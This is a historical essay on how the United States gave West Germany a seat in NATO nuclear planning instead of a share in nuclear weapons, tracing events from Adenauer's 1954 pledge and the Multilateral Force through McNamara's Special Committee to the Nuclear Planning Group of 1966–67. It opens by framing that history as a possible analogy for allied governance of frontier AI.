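# NATO's Nuclear Planning Group: how West Germany was given a voice instead of nuclear weapons, and whether frontier AI allows the same bargain

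## West Germany and nuclear weapons before 1965

The Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) is a committee of NATO defense ministers that has met since April 1967 to discuss the alliance's nuclear weapons. The United States set it up largely for West Germany, which in the early 1960s wanted a share in the ownership of nuclear missiles. Officials in Moscow, London and Washington worried that West Germany would end up wanting missiles of its own. The United States eventually offered it a regular seat in ministers' discussions of nuclear plans, but no weapons. West Germany accepted, let its demand for ownership drop, and in 1969 signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them. The bargain is relevant to AI policy because countries that depend on American or Chinese AI are exposed to "decisions made elsewhere" (Brookings,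 *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Nuclear precedents are already common in the field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on them, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) considers a US-led partnership of allies alongside AI versions of the NPT and its inspectorate. A partnership in which one member holds the technology and the others have a say would roughly resemble the NPG.

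### The 1954 pledge

Before West Germany joined NATO in 1955, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that it would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons "in its territory". He made the declaration at a conference in London on 3 October 1954. Three weeks later, six other West European governments took note of it in a protocol to the defense pact they shared with West Germany, the Western European Union. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that the pledge was "a voluntary act" and that Britain had made no representations to get it, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of debates.

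Within its limits, the pledge was strict. The *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), reproduced in the German history archive GHDI, covers both bombs and parts designed for them, and it counts uranium enriched above 2.1 percent as nuclear fuel. Adenauer also accepted outside inspection. The union's council could lift the ban on some other weapons, such as guided missiles and larger warships, by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander recommended it, but it could not lift the atomic ban this way.

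Adenauer's pledge banned only the manufacture of nuclear weapons on West German soil. It did not stop Bonn from buying a weapon, accepting one from an ally, owning one jointly, paying for one built in another country, or training German soldiers to fire an American one. Most of the quarrels of the next decade were about what the pledge left open. GHDI's introduction to the document describes Bonn as renouncing the "development, production, and use" of atomic weapons, which is much more than Adenauer gave up.

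### Two keys

The first American nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954, according to Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017). By May 1962 there were about 5,000 in NATO Europe, according to *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. Most of the tactical weapons in Western Europe, meant for use on or near a battlefield, were in West Germany (Unredacted, *7,00 Warheads in NATO’s Forces*, 2015).

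In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, NATO's heads of government agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe that allied forces could use in a war. Under the arrangement that followed, called dual-key (or two-key) control, the ally owns and operates the launcher, which might be an aircraft, a missile or a howitzer, while the United States owns the warhead and American soldiers guard it. In a war, the president would have to release the warhead to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, always an American officer, before crews could fit it to the launcher and arm it. The ally would also have to order its own crews to deliver it, so neither government could launch that base's weapons without the other.

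Bonn's key gave it only limited control. American law kept the warheads under American control until release, and the stockpile agreements set no deadline for releasing them, as a US government paper of the period, *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements*, points out. In wartime, a German unit would take its orders from NATO's supreme commander. According to Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Bonn later worried that such a unit might fire on those orders without anyone consulting the German government. The two-key arrangement also covered only German launchers. American troops in West Germany had their own launchers, which needed no German key.

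The Italian government noticed the same gap. It asked for a right of consent over the use of every American nuclear weapon on Italian soil, and Washington agreed after trying to settle for a vague reference to NATO procedures. Bonn had not objected when the weapons arrived in West Germany in the 1950s, or even asked when or how they might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*.

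### The front-line problem

West Germany's location gave Bonn conflicting interests in how nuclear weapons would be used. Bonn needed the Soviet leadership to believe that the United States would use them quickly, because that belief deterred an attack. If deterrence failed, a slow decision would be worst, because the warheads would then fall on Soviet divisions already deep inside West Germany. But even a quick decision would mean nuclear explosions in Germany, and studies and maneuvers in the 1950s had pointed to hundreds of thousands of German dead.

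Officials talked about fingers on the trigger, meaning the power to fire nuclear weapons, and fingers on the safety catch, meaning the power to block their use. If fifteen allies had a vote on firing, any of them might be able to stop it. Michaels finds that German officials understood well that more fingers on the safety catch would make the deterrent less credible, so leaving the decision in Washington had advantages for Bonn. But Bonn wanted Washington to consult it first, above all about weapons fired from German soil or at it.

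Meanwhile, a shift in American strategy was making the problem worse. Under flexible response, NATO would meet an attack first with conventional forces and then use nuclear weapons in stages. The Americans pressed for this strategy for years, but France blocked it, and NATO adopted it only in 1967–68. In the adopted version, the early nuclear strikes would fall on NATO territory, on the Warsaw Pact countries other than the Soviet Union, or at sea, which a German reader would take to mean largely East and West Germany.

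The Americans also could not promise that the stages would hold. In December 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, gave NATO ministers a top secret briefing, which Coleman reproduces in *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*. McNamara reported that the number of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe had grown by almost 60 percent since early 1961. He admitted that nobody knew whether a war fought with them would stay limited, and that answers "may never be available".

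### Secrecy and the Athens Guidelines

For most of the 1950s the allies knew little about the nuclear weapons in NATO's own war plans, because Washington released only limited information about them. Field Marshal Montgomery, the deputy supreme commander, complained of too much "United States Eyes Only" at headquarters. In April 1954 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told NATO's council that Washington would consult the allies when it had time. But he also said in that speech that the alliance must treat nuclear weapons as having become "conventional", which left little reason to consult about their use.

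Even West Germany's top defense officials were confused about who had to approve the use of nuclear warheads. In 1960 Adolf Heusinger, the country's most senior soldier, believed that NATO's supreme commander could not use one without the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council. The defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, thought the American president's authority was enough, and admitted that the vagueness was deliberate.

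From January 1952, Britain had a public American statement that the use of bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", and prime ministers got each new president to renew a fuller set of private understandings. American officials kept the private understandings from the other allies. Documents in the National Security Archive collection show that in 1953 they saw no point in "whetting the appetite of other NATO countries". West Germany got nothing similar until the late 1960s, and what it got then was weaker.

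At Athens in May 1962, NATO's ministers tried to settle when the allies would consult before using nuclear weapons. The secretary general, Dirk Stikker, had suggested weighted voting and a restricted group of states that would decide for the rest, but the Americans would accept neither. The ministers instead approved the Athens Guidelines, under which consultation depended on how much time an attack would leave for it. After a Soviet nuclear attack, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited". After a large conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" consultation. They made their firmest commitment for the most ambiguous case, an aggression short of full-scale invasion that the conventional forces on the spot could not hold. In that case, a decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the council. The communiqué from NATO (1962) also announced special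 procedures for exchanging information about the role of nuclear weapons.

This helped Bonn with half of its problem. Washington confirmed that it would keep the necessary weapons available to the alliance, and the British defense minister, Harold Watkinson, stressed that assurance to the House of Commons (Hansard 1962). But Bonn got very little on how and where the weapons would be used. The phrase "time and circumstances permitting" qualified the whole undertaking, and a 1985 report to the US Senate concluded that consultation was not mandatory. There was also no procedure. A Pentagon paper written two months after Athens called the decision process "obscure" and said the supreme commander would get authority from "unspecified NATO authorities". The Guidelines gave West Germany, where the weapons would explode, no more weight than Iceland. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis,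 Washington hardly consulted NATO.

### The Multilateral Force

Even before the Athens meeting, officials were telling reporters that guidelines would be no substitute for a NATO missile force, according to *Nuclear Arms*, a news agency story from April 1962. TIME judged the proposed force virtually dead in *NATO: Substitute for Bombs*, but the proposal survived for two more years.

The United States first proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF) to the NATO council in December 1960, and President Kennedy revived the idea two years later. In February 1963 the plan changed to a fleet of surface ships. Under the version being negotiated, 25 ships would carry eight Polaris missiles each. Several nations would own the fleet jointly and supply mixed crews, so that no one country could take control of a ship. NATO's supreme commander would command the fleet, but no missile could be launched without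 American consent. Bonn expected to pay about 40 percent of the cost, as much as the United States. Kennedy had warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face 25 nuclear-armed nations. Alberque describes the fleet as partly a way to give Bonn a greater voice while preventing a German bomb.

By the end of 1964 the plan for a Multilateral Force (MLF) had stalled. A working group of eight NATO countries had been stuck for a year on legal, political and technical questions. France opposed the plan because it would strengthen American leadership. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard then damaged the case for it by suggesting, first privately and then publicly, that Bonn and Washington could go ahead alone if the others would not agree, which was what the others feared. In December the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Americans that Moscow would regard an MLF in any form as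 a hostile act. President Johnson, who had always been lukewarm at best, ordered officials to stop pressing the allies and deliberately leaked the order.

Britain's new Labour government proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF). It would combine most of Britain's nuclear bombers, the British Polaris submarines, at least as many American ones, any forces France chose to contribute, and a mixed-crew surface fleet in which the non-nuclear allies could take part. Johnson concluded that any plan acceptable to Bonn would be unacceptable to London, and vice versa. Strauss said the ANF proposal had killed the earlier plan for a Multilateral Force, though neither fleet was ever built.

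A nonproliferation treaty also depended on whether the jointly owned force went ahead. In April 1963 Washington had shown Moscow a short draft of what became the NPT. The final text bars nuclear-armed states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly, and bars the other parties from receiving them. The Americans wanted the treaty to allow a jointly owned force. The Soviets saw such a force as the first step toward German ownership, and in the fall of 1963 Gromyko offered to sign if Washington dropped the plan.

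Officials called joint ownership of nuclear weapons, with or without joint control, the "hardware solution". The alternative was consultation, which meant a right to be informed, to be heard and to help draft plans, but no power to fire the weapons or forbid their use.

### Security and status

How far consultation could replace nuclear hardware depended on why Bonn wanted the hardware. It had two motives, which are easy to confuse. The first was security. After Sputnik, Europeans doubted that an American president would risk American cities for theirs, and some called for a deterrent that needed no American permission. The MLF could not give them that, since the Americans kept their veto. According to McNamara's 1963 briefing, moving a fraction of the alliance's missiles to ships off Europe would also not change the character of any war in which NATO used its strategic forces. Optimists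 in Bonn might have hoped that the veto would one day lapse. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, feared that it would, and predicted that the Germans would begin by pushing for majority votes.

As insurance alone, the fleet was poor value for West Germany, which would have paid 40 percent of the bill. It seems more sensible as a way to gain status. Britain had the bomb, and France tested one in 1960. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle had proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct NATO's nuclear strategy. Even the ANF treated members differently, with submarines for the nuclear powers and shared surface ships for everyone else. Denis Healey, the British defense secretary, said a leading German politician had warned him that public pressure for a German deterrent would become irresistible within five years if Britain and France kept theirs. This is hearsay about an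 unnamed politician, and the German government had said nothing of the kind. Still, the complaint was about British and French weapons, so better information about American war plans would not have resolved it. A seat among the few ministers who discussed those plans might have, and in May 1965 McNamara proposed a committee that would offer one.

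## McNamara's Special Committee, May 1965 to July 1966

On 31 May 1965, at a meeting of NATO defense ministers in Paris, McNamara proposed a "Select Committee" of four or five ministers to study how the allies could take a larger part in planning for the use of nuclear weapons. He had not described the idea to the other governments beforehand. The study would include the American strategic forces, the long-range bombers and missiles aimed mainly at the Soviet Union. The ministers would also look for ways to improve communications so that governments could consult each other in a crisis. *The Special Committee* (Hughes, 1966) is the most detailed record of the next sixteen months. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote it to judge whether such a committee could satisfy the Europeans.

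At the same Paris meeting, McNamara denied rumors from West Germany that the United States might take its nuclear weapons out of Europe. He announced that the number of warheads there would be double the 1961 figure within a year. According to TIME's *Tidying the War Room*, the likely members of the new committee were the United States, Britain, West Germany and France, if de Gaulle would join.

Washington had already tried smaller steps. After a ministerial meeting in Ottawa in 1963, NATO opened the nuclear planning staff at the supreme commander's headquarters to officers who were neither American nor British. It also sent non-American officers to US Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha and gave the supreme commander a Belgian general as his nuclear deputy. Hughes thought none of this had led to meaningful consultation. It also hadn't given West Germany a special place, which he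 considered central to the alliance's nuclear problem and which a committee of four or five would provide.

Chancellor Erhard told McNamara on 8 June that he liked the idea. His officials were warier and told the American embassy in Bonn that people would see the committee as a substitute for the MLF. American officials replied that the committee would be in addition to any joint force. But Alberque finds that the proposal in effect pre-empted the eight-nation group still negotiating the fleet, a group Belgium and Turkey had already left. The Soviet delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks protested at once that West Germany would now help plan nuclear strategy and share control of the weapons. American officials could not tell whether the Soviets meant it or were trying to divide NATO.

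France told NATO's council on 7 July that it saw "no usefulness" in the committee and would stay out. Hughes presumed that France saw the committee as another US attempt to extend its influence in Europe.

### Ten members and a drawing of lots

Almost everyone else wanted to join, and when Manlio Brosio, NATO's secretary general, visited Washington in October 1965, he warned McNamara that the committee would have to be larger than planned. Brosio thought the French might possibly attend if the others kept the joint force off the agenda. McNamara answered that the French were welcome, but that he would not restrict the discussion to bring them in. According to the *Circular Airgram From the Department of State* (1965), which summarizes the visit, Brosio was convinced that West Germany would eventually want its own weapons unless it shared nuclear responsibility within NATO. The Americans agreed,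 although a year later Hughes thought a German national force quite unlikely.

By the fall the Select Committee had ten members and a new name, the Special Committee. Only France, Iceland, Luxembourg, Norway and Portugal stayed out. The growth defeated the original purpose, since Washington would not discuss its most sensitive plans in front of ten delegations. The solution was to divide the work among three groups and discuss these plans in only one. The United States and Britain sat on all three. The table combines Hughes's account with the press releases in NATO's document collection *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017).

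| Working group | Task | Other members | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, data exchange | Work out what intelligence and other data governments would need in order to consult | Belgium, Canada, Greece | Britain |
| II, communications | Find out whether NATO's links were fast and good enough for consultation in an emergency | Canada, Denmark, Netherlands | Netherlands |
| III, nuclear planning | Discuss nuclear policy | Italy, Turkey, West Germany | United States |

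Brosio chaired the full committee, which could make recommendations to the council but could not make decisions. It was temporary but had no set end date.

The Americans wanted four countries in the Nuclear Planning Working Group: themselves, Britain, West Germany and Italy. Diplomats had settled nearly everything except the membership before the ministers met in Paris on 27 November 1965. The Dutch ambassador to NATO had advised his government to be flexible, but the cabinet overruled him and instructed its defense minister, Piet de Jong, to insist on a seat for a smaller country, by which it meant the Netherlands.

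Canada, Turkey and Belgium all objected to the assumption that the Dutch could speak for the smaller allies. An argument over lunch and several telephone calls to The Hague did not settle the matter. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, written just after the meeting, the ministers finally withdrew to a private room and drew lots. Turkey won, and so became one of the five countries that would hear about American targeting. Canada, which had also wanted to discuss nuclear planning, got places on both of the other groups as consolation. The Dutch, who had forced the creation of the fifth seat, went to the communications group.

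### Paris, 27 November 1965

Once the ministers had settled the seating, McNamara told them how many nuclear warheads were in Europe, broken down by type, host country and the nationality of the forces that would deliver them. He gave both the numbers and the yields for the American strategic forces, but left out the yields of the weapons in Europe. The security rules allowed ministers to share the figures within their own governments with officials who needed to know. A West German minister could therefore tell such colleagues how many warheads were in their country and whose aircraft and missiles would carry them. The American mission heard no skepticism, in the meeting or in conversations around it, about whether Washington really meant to consult.

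Healey drew a conclusion from the figures that suited London. He argued that NATO had all the nuclear hardware it could conceivably need and plenty of military machinery for releasing it, but no political machinery through which governments could decide to use it. Without that, he said, the rest was "irrelevant". He wanted the ministers to begin with realistic plans for the weapons they already had. He thought it "futile" to discuss owning nuclear weapons collectively until they knew how they would use them, which meant a long delay for the MLF.

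Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the West German defense minister, objected at the meeting that no country could depend entirely on the decisions of others for its security, and that technical improvements alone would not be enough. He made clear that Bonn did not regard the committee as a substitute for a collective nuclear force, and German officials repeated this to the Americans in private afterward. They feared that the committee would draw attention away from the MLF, and they disliked the number of British seats.

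Paul Hellyer, the Canadian minister, asked the hardest questions. NATO's supreme commander had indicated that he would look to the council for guidance on using nuclear weapons. Hellyer asked whether the council would have to be unanimous, whether one country could veto a commander's use of the weapons, and what would happen if one or two governments delayed or if the commander had permission from some allies but not others. Nobody answered him directly. The ministers seemed to assume that each government would decide in its own capital and use the council to exchange information and compare reactions. This was roughly the position under the Athens Guidelines three years earlier.

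Other ministers made proposals too. The Greek minister argued that if the nuclear powers could veto the use of the weapons, the countries hosting them should have a matching responsibility, a principle that would have helped Bonn. Giulio Andreotti of Italy suggested a "political state of vigilance", a quiet alert that the council could declare before the more alarming military ones. Turkey proposed giving commanders advance authority to use tactical weapons in an emergency without political consultation, an idea the American mission did not expect to hear again.

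Before the delegations left, McNamara and the mission agreed on how to run the nuclear planning group. The United States would chair the group and draft the papers, consulting Britain and West Germany closely as it did so. Bonn would thus help shape the papers before the full group of five met.

France tried once to stop this work, at the NATO ministerial meeting in mid-December, when its foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, sought to have the Special Committee end in the spring. A second State Department *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, sent that week, describes his attack as half-hearted and his retreat as a "quiet capitulation" after a day of claiming victory. De Gaulle faced a run-off election within days and did not want a public dispute. In the mission's view, the other allies had also concluded that NATO could manage without France, though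 inconveniently.

### How much to tell the allies

On 15 February 1966, two days before the Nuclear Planning Working Group first met, officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed what they wanted from it. The minutes, preserved with a covering note by U. Alexis Johnson in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, give an unusually frank account of McNamara's purpose.

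John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who spoke for McNamara at the meeting, explained that McNamara wanted the Europeans more involved in the details of nuclear problems. By "the Europeans" McNamara meant the Germans, and von Hassel in particular. He would have preferred three-way talks with the British and the Germans, mainly for "educating the Germans". The Italians objected strongly to any three-way arrangement, and the State Department advised him not to ignore them.

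The theory was that allies who knew what American officials knew would come to think as they did. Alexis Johnson asked outright whether the United States was trying to press its own conclusions on the allies. McNaughton admitted that to some extent it was, but said McNamara knew he should not overdo it. McNaughton's example was the conclusion that NATO needed no more medium-range missiles. This was awkward for Bonn, because if von Hassel accepted it, he would lose the military argument for the MLF.

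Alexis Johnson saw "a very real dilemma". To make the committee useful, the Americans would have to discuss current nuclear planning thoroughly with the other members, but that would mean releasing military secrets and exposing sensitive dealings between heads of government, presumably including the private understandings with Britain. Worst of all, it would force the Americans to decide how much of a voice they were prepared to give. Johnson wrote that there was "obviously a point beyond which we are not prepared to go", and he left the president and his senior advisers to decide where that point was. In the meantime, he wanted American staff to draft proposals for as much allied participation as possible, but to flag every disclosure and commitment for review.

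The officials had already faced the dilemma on a small scale. Alexis Johnson doubted that a president in an acute crisis would relish "14 colored phones ringing in his office". The communications group could not work properly because the United States would not release data on its secure telephones. The Pentagon was willing to brief ministers on its strategic forces but not to hand out the briefing materials, so the officials considered inviting allied experts to study them in Washington.

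On some subjects, such as missile defenses and nuclear land mines in Europe, more openness would not be enough, because the Americans either had no settled answer or had one that raised major policy questions. McNaughton liked the idea of discussing missile defense with the Germans, but he expected them to conclude that it was just fine for Germany, "and what do we do then?" General Andrew Goodpaster, from the Joint Chiefs, was calmer and thought it healthy for the allies to learn that the Americans did not know everything.

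The minutes also show that McNamara's hopes differed from the official position. Officials had assured Brosio that the committee and the joint force were parallel projects, each valid on its own. Bonn had insisted in a paper to Washington that the committee should not compete with the hardware solution. The officials agreed to make the committee as meaningful as they could "without prejudice" to that solution, and Alexis Johnson criticized the British for pushing the committee as a replacement. Yet McNaughton told the same meeting that McNamara did see the committee as a possible alternative to hardware, and that he had cautioned McNamara against pushing too fast.

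### Washington, February 1966

The five ministers met in Washington on 17 and 18 February. The Americans had arranged the agenda around the worries of the countries without nuclear weapons. According to Hughes, these countries wanted assurance that an attack on them would bring a timely nuclear response, that nobody would launch nuclear strikes prematurely, least of all from their territory, and that the allies would share the risk of nuclear devastation as equally as possible.

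Each request was reasonable, but the first two conflicted, as did Bonn's own interests. West Germany, on the front line, could hardly face the same risk as its allies unless NATO answered an invasion mainly by striking the Soviet Union, which would invite Soviet strikes on the United States. Hughes does not record that the Americans gave any of the three assurances. The Americans then explained how they assessed the Soviet threat and how they planned, bought, deployed and targeted their strategic weapons.

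By all accounts the meeting went well. After the first session McNamara said that he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years. The ministers recorded in their agreed minute that the general size of NATO's nuclear forces was adequate and that more work was needed on how the non-nuclear countries could take part in planning. Von Hassel repeated that the committee would not by itself satisfy German interests, but this time he did not press the case for a collective force.

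### London, April 1966

The second meeting, on 28 and 29 April, dealt with tactical nuclear weapons, the ones most likely to explode in Germany. NATO's supreme commanders for Europe and the Atlantic briefed the ministers in detail on the tactical weapons they had. British officials then presented lessons from war games Britain had held in Germany in 1963 and 1965 to test how useful such weapons would be.

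The ministers agreed that NATO had enough tactical nuclear weapons, but also that the weapons had definite limits. In a conflict short of general war, the ministers could not easily predict whether NATO would gain by using them first. Fallout would land on allied territory, and the fighting might escalate. McNamara had told NATO's ministers much the same in December 1963. Now the West German defense minister had agreed to a minute recording that doubt, partly on the strength of British evidence.

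The conclusion was uncomfortable for Bonn, which relied on the threat of early nuclear use. The discussion did not settle what should replace that threat. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Special Committee. Meeting of the Nuclear Planning Working Group* (1966) describes the London talks as open-ended, the subject as more complex than expected, and opinions in NATO as divergent. The ministers agreed to continue, and in their minute they raised the idea of a permanent body to replace the committee.

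In London, von Hassel also omitted his usual statement. Hughes writes that he "seemed relaxed" about hardware and did not feel he had to reserve the German position.

Almost none of this reached the public. On 25 May the Labour MP Philip Noel-Baker asked Healey to publish the results of his discussions with McNamara and the other NATO powers on using nuclear weapons in Europe, and Healey answered only "No" (Hansard, 1966).

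### Paris, July 1966

By the summer the two lesser groups had largely finished their inquiries. The data group found that most of the information governments would need in a crisis existed somewhere in NATO, but NATO handled it badly. The communications group concluded that the allies needed more networks to consult in time.

The full Special Committee met in Paris on 26 July, mainly so that ministers outside the nuclear planning group would feel included. Norway and Portugal attended as new members, bringing the membership to twelve. The three chairmen reported, and the ministers received many of the papers written for the nuclear planning group.

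That afternoon the five met briefly on their own. The Americans wanted them to approve a permanent organization immediately, but the British and the Germans were reluctant. In March France had caused a crisis in NATO by announcing that it would leave the alliance's military structure. Healey and von Hassel did not want to provoke France further, or offend the smaller allies, by creating an exclusive body then. The five postponed the decision until September.

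Healey then tried to have the hardware solution dropped for good. An American draft had listed joint or collective nuclear sharing among the subjects for the permanent group, and Healey proposed deleting it. He explained that some members of the British government thought the subject should be formally abandoned when the new group was set up. Von Hassel agreed, on condition that the record showed that ministers had not excluded hardware from what the group could discuss.

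In July von Hassel again raised the reservation he had left out in April, but in a much weaker form. In November he had insisted that a committee could not replace a collective force, and in February that it could not satisfy Bonn by itself. By July he was asking only that nobody rule the subject out. He had other reasons to retreat besides contentment with the committee. The allies had stopped examining specific plans for a joint force at the end of 1965. In July 1966 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told von Hassel and the foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, that American policy had not changed, but that he personally saw no sense in holding out for something that was becoming harder to get. The evidence for the April silence is also thin. It rests on an American official's impression of von Hassel's mood, and von Hassel could have stopped repeating the demand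 without giving it up.

### Education, persuasion or influence

The historian Timothy Sayle interprets McNamara's policy as an offer of "nuclear education". In his account, American officials gradually realized that some of NATO's worst tensions came from the allies' ignorance of the American arsenal's size and purpose. They responded haltingly at first, for example by briefing allied military representatives on nuclear data in February 1963. McNamara eventually decided that educating the allies would serve American interests best.

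Sayle's account of what McNamara intended seems right. The February 1966 minutes fit it closely, down to the word McNaughton used. Healey remembered the purpose similarly, though he credited both McNamara and himself. He told the broadcaster WGBH that the two of them had agreed to set up a nuclear planning group to try to compel NATO's defense ministers at least to consider the problem of nuclear war in Europe.

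Ignorance may not have been Bonn's main trouble, since briefings changed neither West Germany's location nor its status. Some of what von Hassel learned might even make him more demanding, as McNaughton feared would happen with missile defense. At least some of Bonn's objections came from knowing the facts, so education could not resolve them.

The minutes on adequate forces look more like persuasion. The ministers reached the conclusion McNamara wanted after American officers and allied commanders briefed them, and in February they could not take the material home to check it. But they had independent reasons to accept the conclusion. Healey had held that view since November, before the group's first session. Von Hassel could agree that NATO had enough warheads and still want a share in owning some.

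There is little sign before August 1966 that the allies had influence, in the sense of changing what the Americans planned to do. Hughes names no weapon, target or war plan that Washington altered because an ally asked. The allies had more success on procedure. The Dutch forced the Americans to accept a fifth seat, and London and Bonn delayed the permanent group. McNamara also gave ministers figures that Washington had long guarded, and he listened to their questions. This may have been enough to relieve the pressure for something more. Stoddart (2012), in *Britain, America and Allied Tactical Nuclear Operations, 1966–1970*, judges that the move to a Nuclear Planning Group eased European demands for a say in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

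The agreement also helped McNamara at home. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson dated 21 September (Defense Department, 1966), he wrote that he believed NATO's nuclear forces were now adequate and that the ministers of the working group agreed. One of them was von Hassel, whose government was still officially asking for a share in a joint force.

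## From temporary committee to permanent group, September 1966 to April 1967

On 22 September 1966, the day before the five ministers of the Nuclear Planning Working Group met in Rome, Thomas Hughes sent the acting secretary of state his paper on whether the Special Committee could satisfy "European nuclear aspirations". He concluded that it probably could, mainly because there was much less to satisfy than a few years earlier.

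He began by narrowing the problem to West Germany, the only country still actively asking for a change. In the early 1960s several European governments had wanted a larger part in nuclear decisions because they were worried about Berlin, flexible response, and the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Those worries had faded. Britain and France had nuclear weapons of their own. Italy, in his judgment, mostly wanted a place on any important NATO body, and several smaller allies wanted to be present when the others dealt with the Germans.

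Even there, the pressure was falling. The allies had stopped studying plans for a joint force at the end of 1965, and Bonn did not want to add to the crisis France had caused in NATO. War seemed less likely than it had in 1961. Many Germans wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, which a new campaign for hardware would damage. Bonn could expect little enthusiasm from most allies and fierce opposition from France, given its experience with the MLF. Britain and others wanted a non-proliferation treaty and thought that any German share in controlling nuclear weapons would ruin the chance of one. Bonn could also now raise its concerns in the committee.

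Only the last of these reasons concerns consultation. The rest are reasons to stop asking for something that had become less urgent or harder to get, and most of them would have applied even if McNamara had never proposed a committee. Hughes did not try to separate the reasons. He noted that German pressure had diminished "concurrently" with the committee's success, which does not show that the committee caused the decline.

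He thought a permanent committee could meet what remained of Bonn's wishes, and he was most confident that it would meet the wish for status. NATO had just abolished its Standing Group, through which American, British and French officers had directed the alliance's military planning without a German member. The new body would therefore be NATO's only "inner circle", and West Germany would be a permanent member. He was more guarded about security, expecting the Germans to gain a greater "sense of participation" in nuclear policy, which is a weaker claim than that they would participate.

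Hughes conceded that European doubts about the American guarantee would persist, whatever American officials promised, and that Bonn still had very little say over when and where nuclear weapons would be used. Bonn's minimum demands might still include "some semblance" of a hardware arrangement. His forecast assumed that East–West tension would not rise sharply and that the new body would keep up the committee's momentum. He thought it would help if the allies could find a way to consult in time in an emergency, which they had not yet done. He also suggested that Bonn could gain prestige from taking an active part in deployment and targeting, though so far the Americans had mainly briefed the ministers on these subjects.

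He could only infer what Bonn wanted from what German ministers told Americans, or had stopped telling them. He expected Erhard, Schröder and von Hassel to go on asking for hardware "at least for the record", but within ten weeks none of the three held the same office. He also could not know that on the day he signed the paper, Secretary of State Dean Rusk was in New York proposing to Gromyko that their governments draft the central articles of the NPT together.

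### Rome and Washington

Hughes thought the British and the Germans might postpone the decision again, as they had in July, but they did not. The ministers finished in one day in Rome instead of the two they had set aside, and recommended "a framework of permanent arrangements" for nuclear planning. They hoped the full Special Committee would act on the recommendation before the December council. The heading of the communiqué, which NATO reprints, already called them the Nuclear Planning Group.

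The draft mandate sent to Rome covered policies and plans for using nuclear weapons, better arrangements for consulting about their use, and the modernization of existing weapons and development of new ones. It did not include joint ownership, which Healey had persuaded the others to drop in July. Hughes traces Healey's request to Britain's interest in a non-proliferation treaty. All that remained of Bonn's claim in the plans for the new body was the sentence von Hassel had secured in the July record, which left hardware open for discussion.

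Three days after Rome, Erhard was in Washington. William Foster, whose arms control agency was working for the treaty, wanted to use the visit to end the MLF proposal. On 30 August he had advised Rusk that Johnson should tell Erhard a hardware solution was no longer under consideration, and that the Americans should then tell the Soviets. According to Alberque, Erhard told Johnson on 26 September that "nobody was expecting a hardware solution any longer", provided Germans knew how much say they would get in strategy. In their joint statement the next day, the two leaders recommended a permanent nuclear planning committee in NATO.

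Erhard's concession in September was small, because he gave up a claim to a share in a fleet that Johnson no longer meant to build. Leddy (1969), who had run European affairs at the State Department, recalled in an interview that Johnson had decided to put the joint force "to bed" around December 1965, though he was unsure of the date. In April 1966, Alberque finds, Johnson ordered the State and Defense Departments to draw up proposals for allied participation in nuclear planning, and told them to leave out mixed-crew forces.

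Erhard also had a more pressing problem, a dispute over German payments for American troops. The dispute takes up nearly all of the U.S. State Department's *Telephone Conversation Between President Johnson and Secretary of Defense McNamara* from that evening.

### A new government and a new committee

Erhard's coalition partners, the Free Democrats, left his government in October over the budget. On 1 December Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in a coalition with the Social Democrats. Their leader, Willy Brandt, until then the mayor of West Berlin, became foreign minister. Schröder moved from the foreign ministry to defense, replacing von Hassel.

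In his first policy statement to parliament, on 13 December, Kiesinger declared that West Germany sought neither national control nor national ownership of nuclear weapons. Read strictly, this ruled out a German bomb, which no government in Bonn had asked for, and left open a share in a joint force. But Kiesinger and Brandt could drop the demand for such a force more easily than Erhard and von Hassel, who had spent years making it publicly. The new government also made it policy to improve relations with the East. Three months earlier, Hughes had listed the wish for better relations as one reason German pressure for hardware was falling. On 14 December the American, British and French foreign ministers, meeting with Brandt, took note of Bonn's intention to develop human, economic and cultural contacts with East Germany.

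On the same day, NATO's defense planning committee approved two permanent nuclear bodies. France took no part in the discussion and did not associate itself with the result. The ministers called their decision "a further step in the process initiated at Athens in 1962", and the final communiqué announced both bodies. The Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee (NDAC) would deal with policy and was open to every member of the alliance. Under it, a Nuclear Planning Group of seven members would handle the detailed work.

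The ministers also approved new arrangements for exchanging information in a crisis and, in principle, a new communications network. They examined a Special Committee report on the procedure for consulting, agreed that the subject needed further study, and asked Brosio and the allies' ambassadors to work out how to continue. When NATO declared that the Special Committee had completed its task, it still had not announced an answer to the questions Hellyer had raised a year earlier about unanimity and delay.

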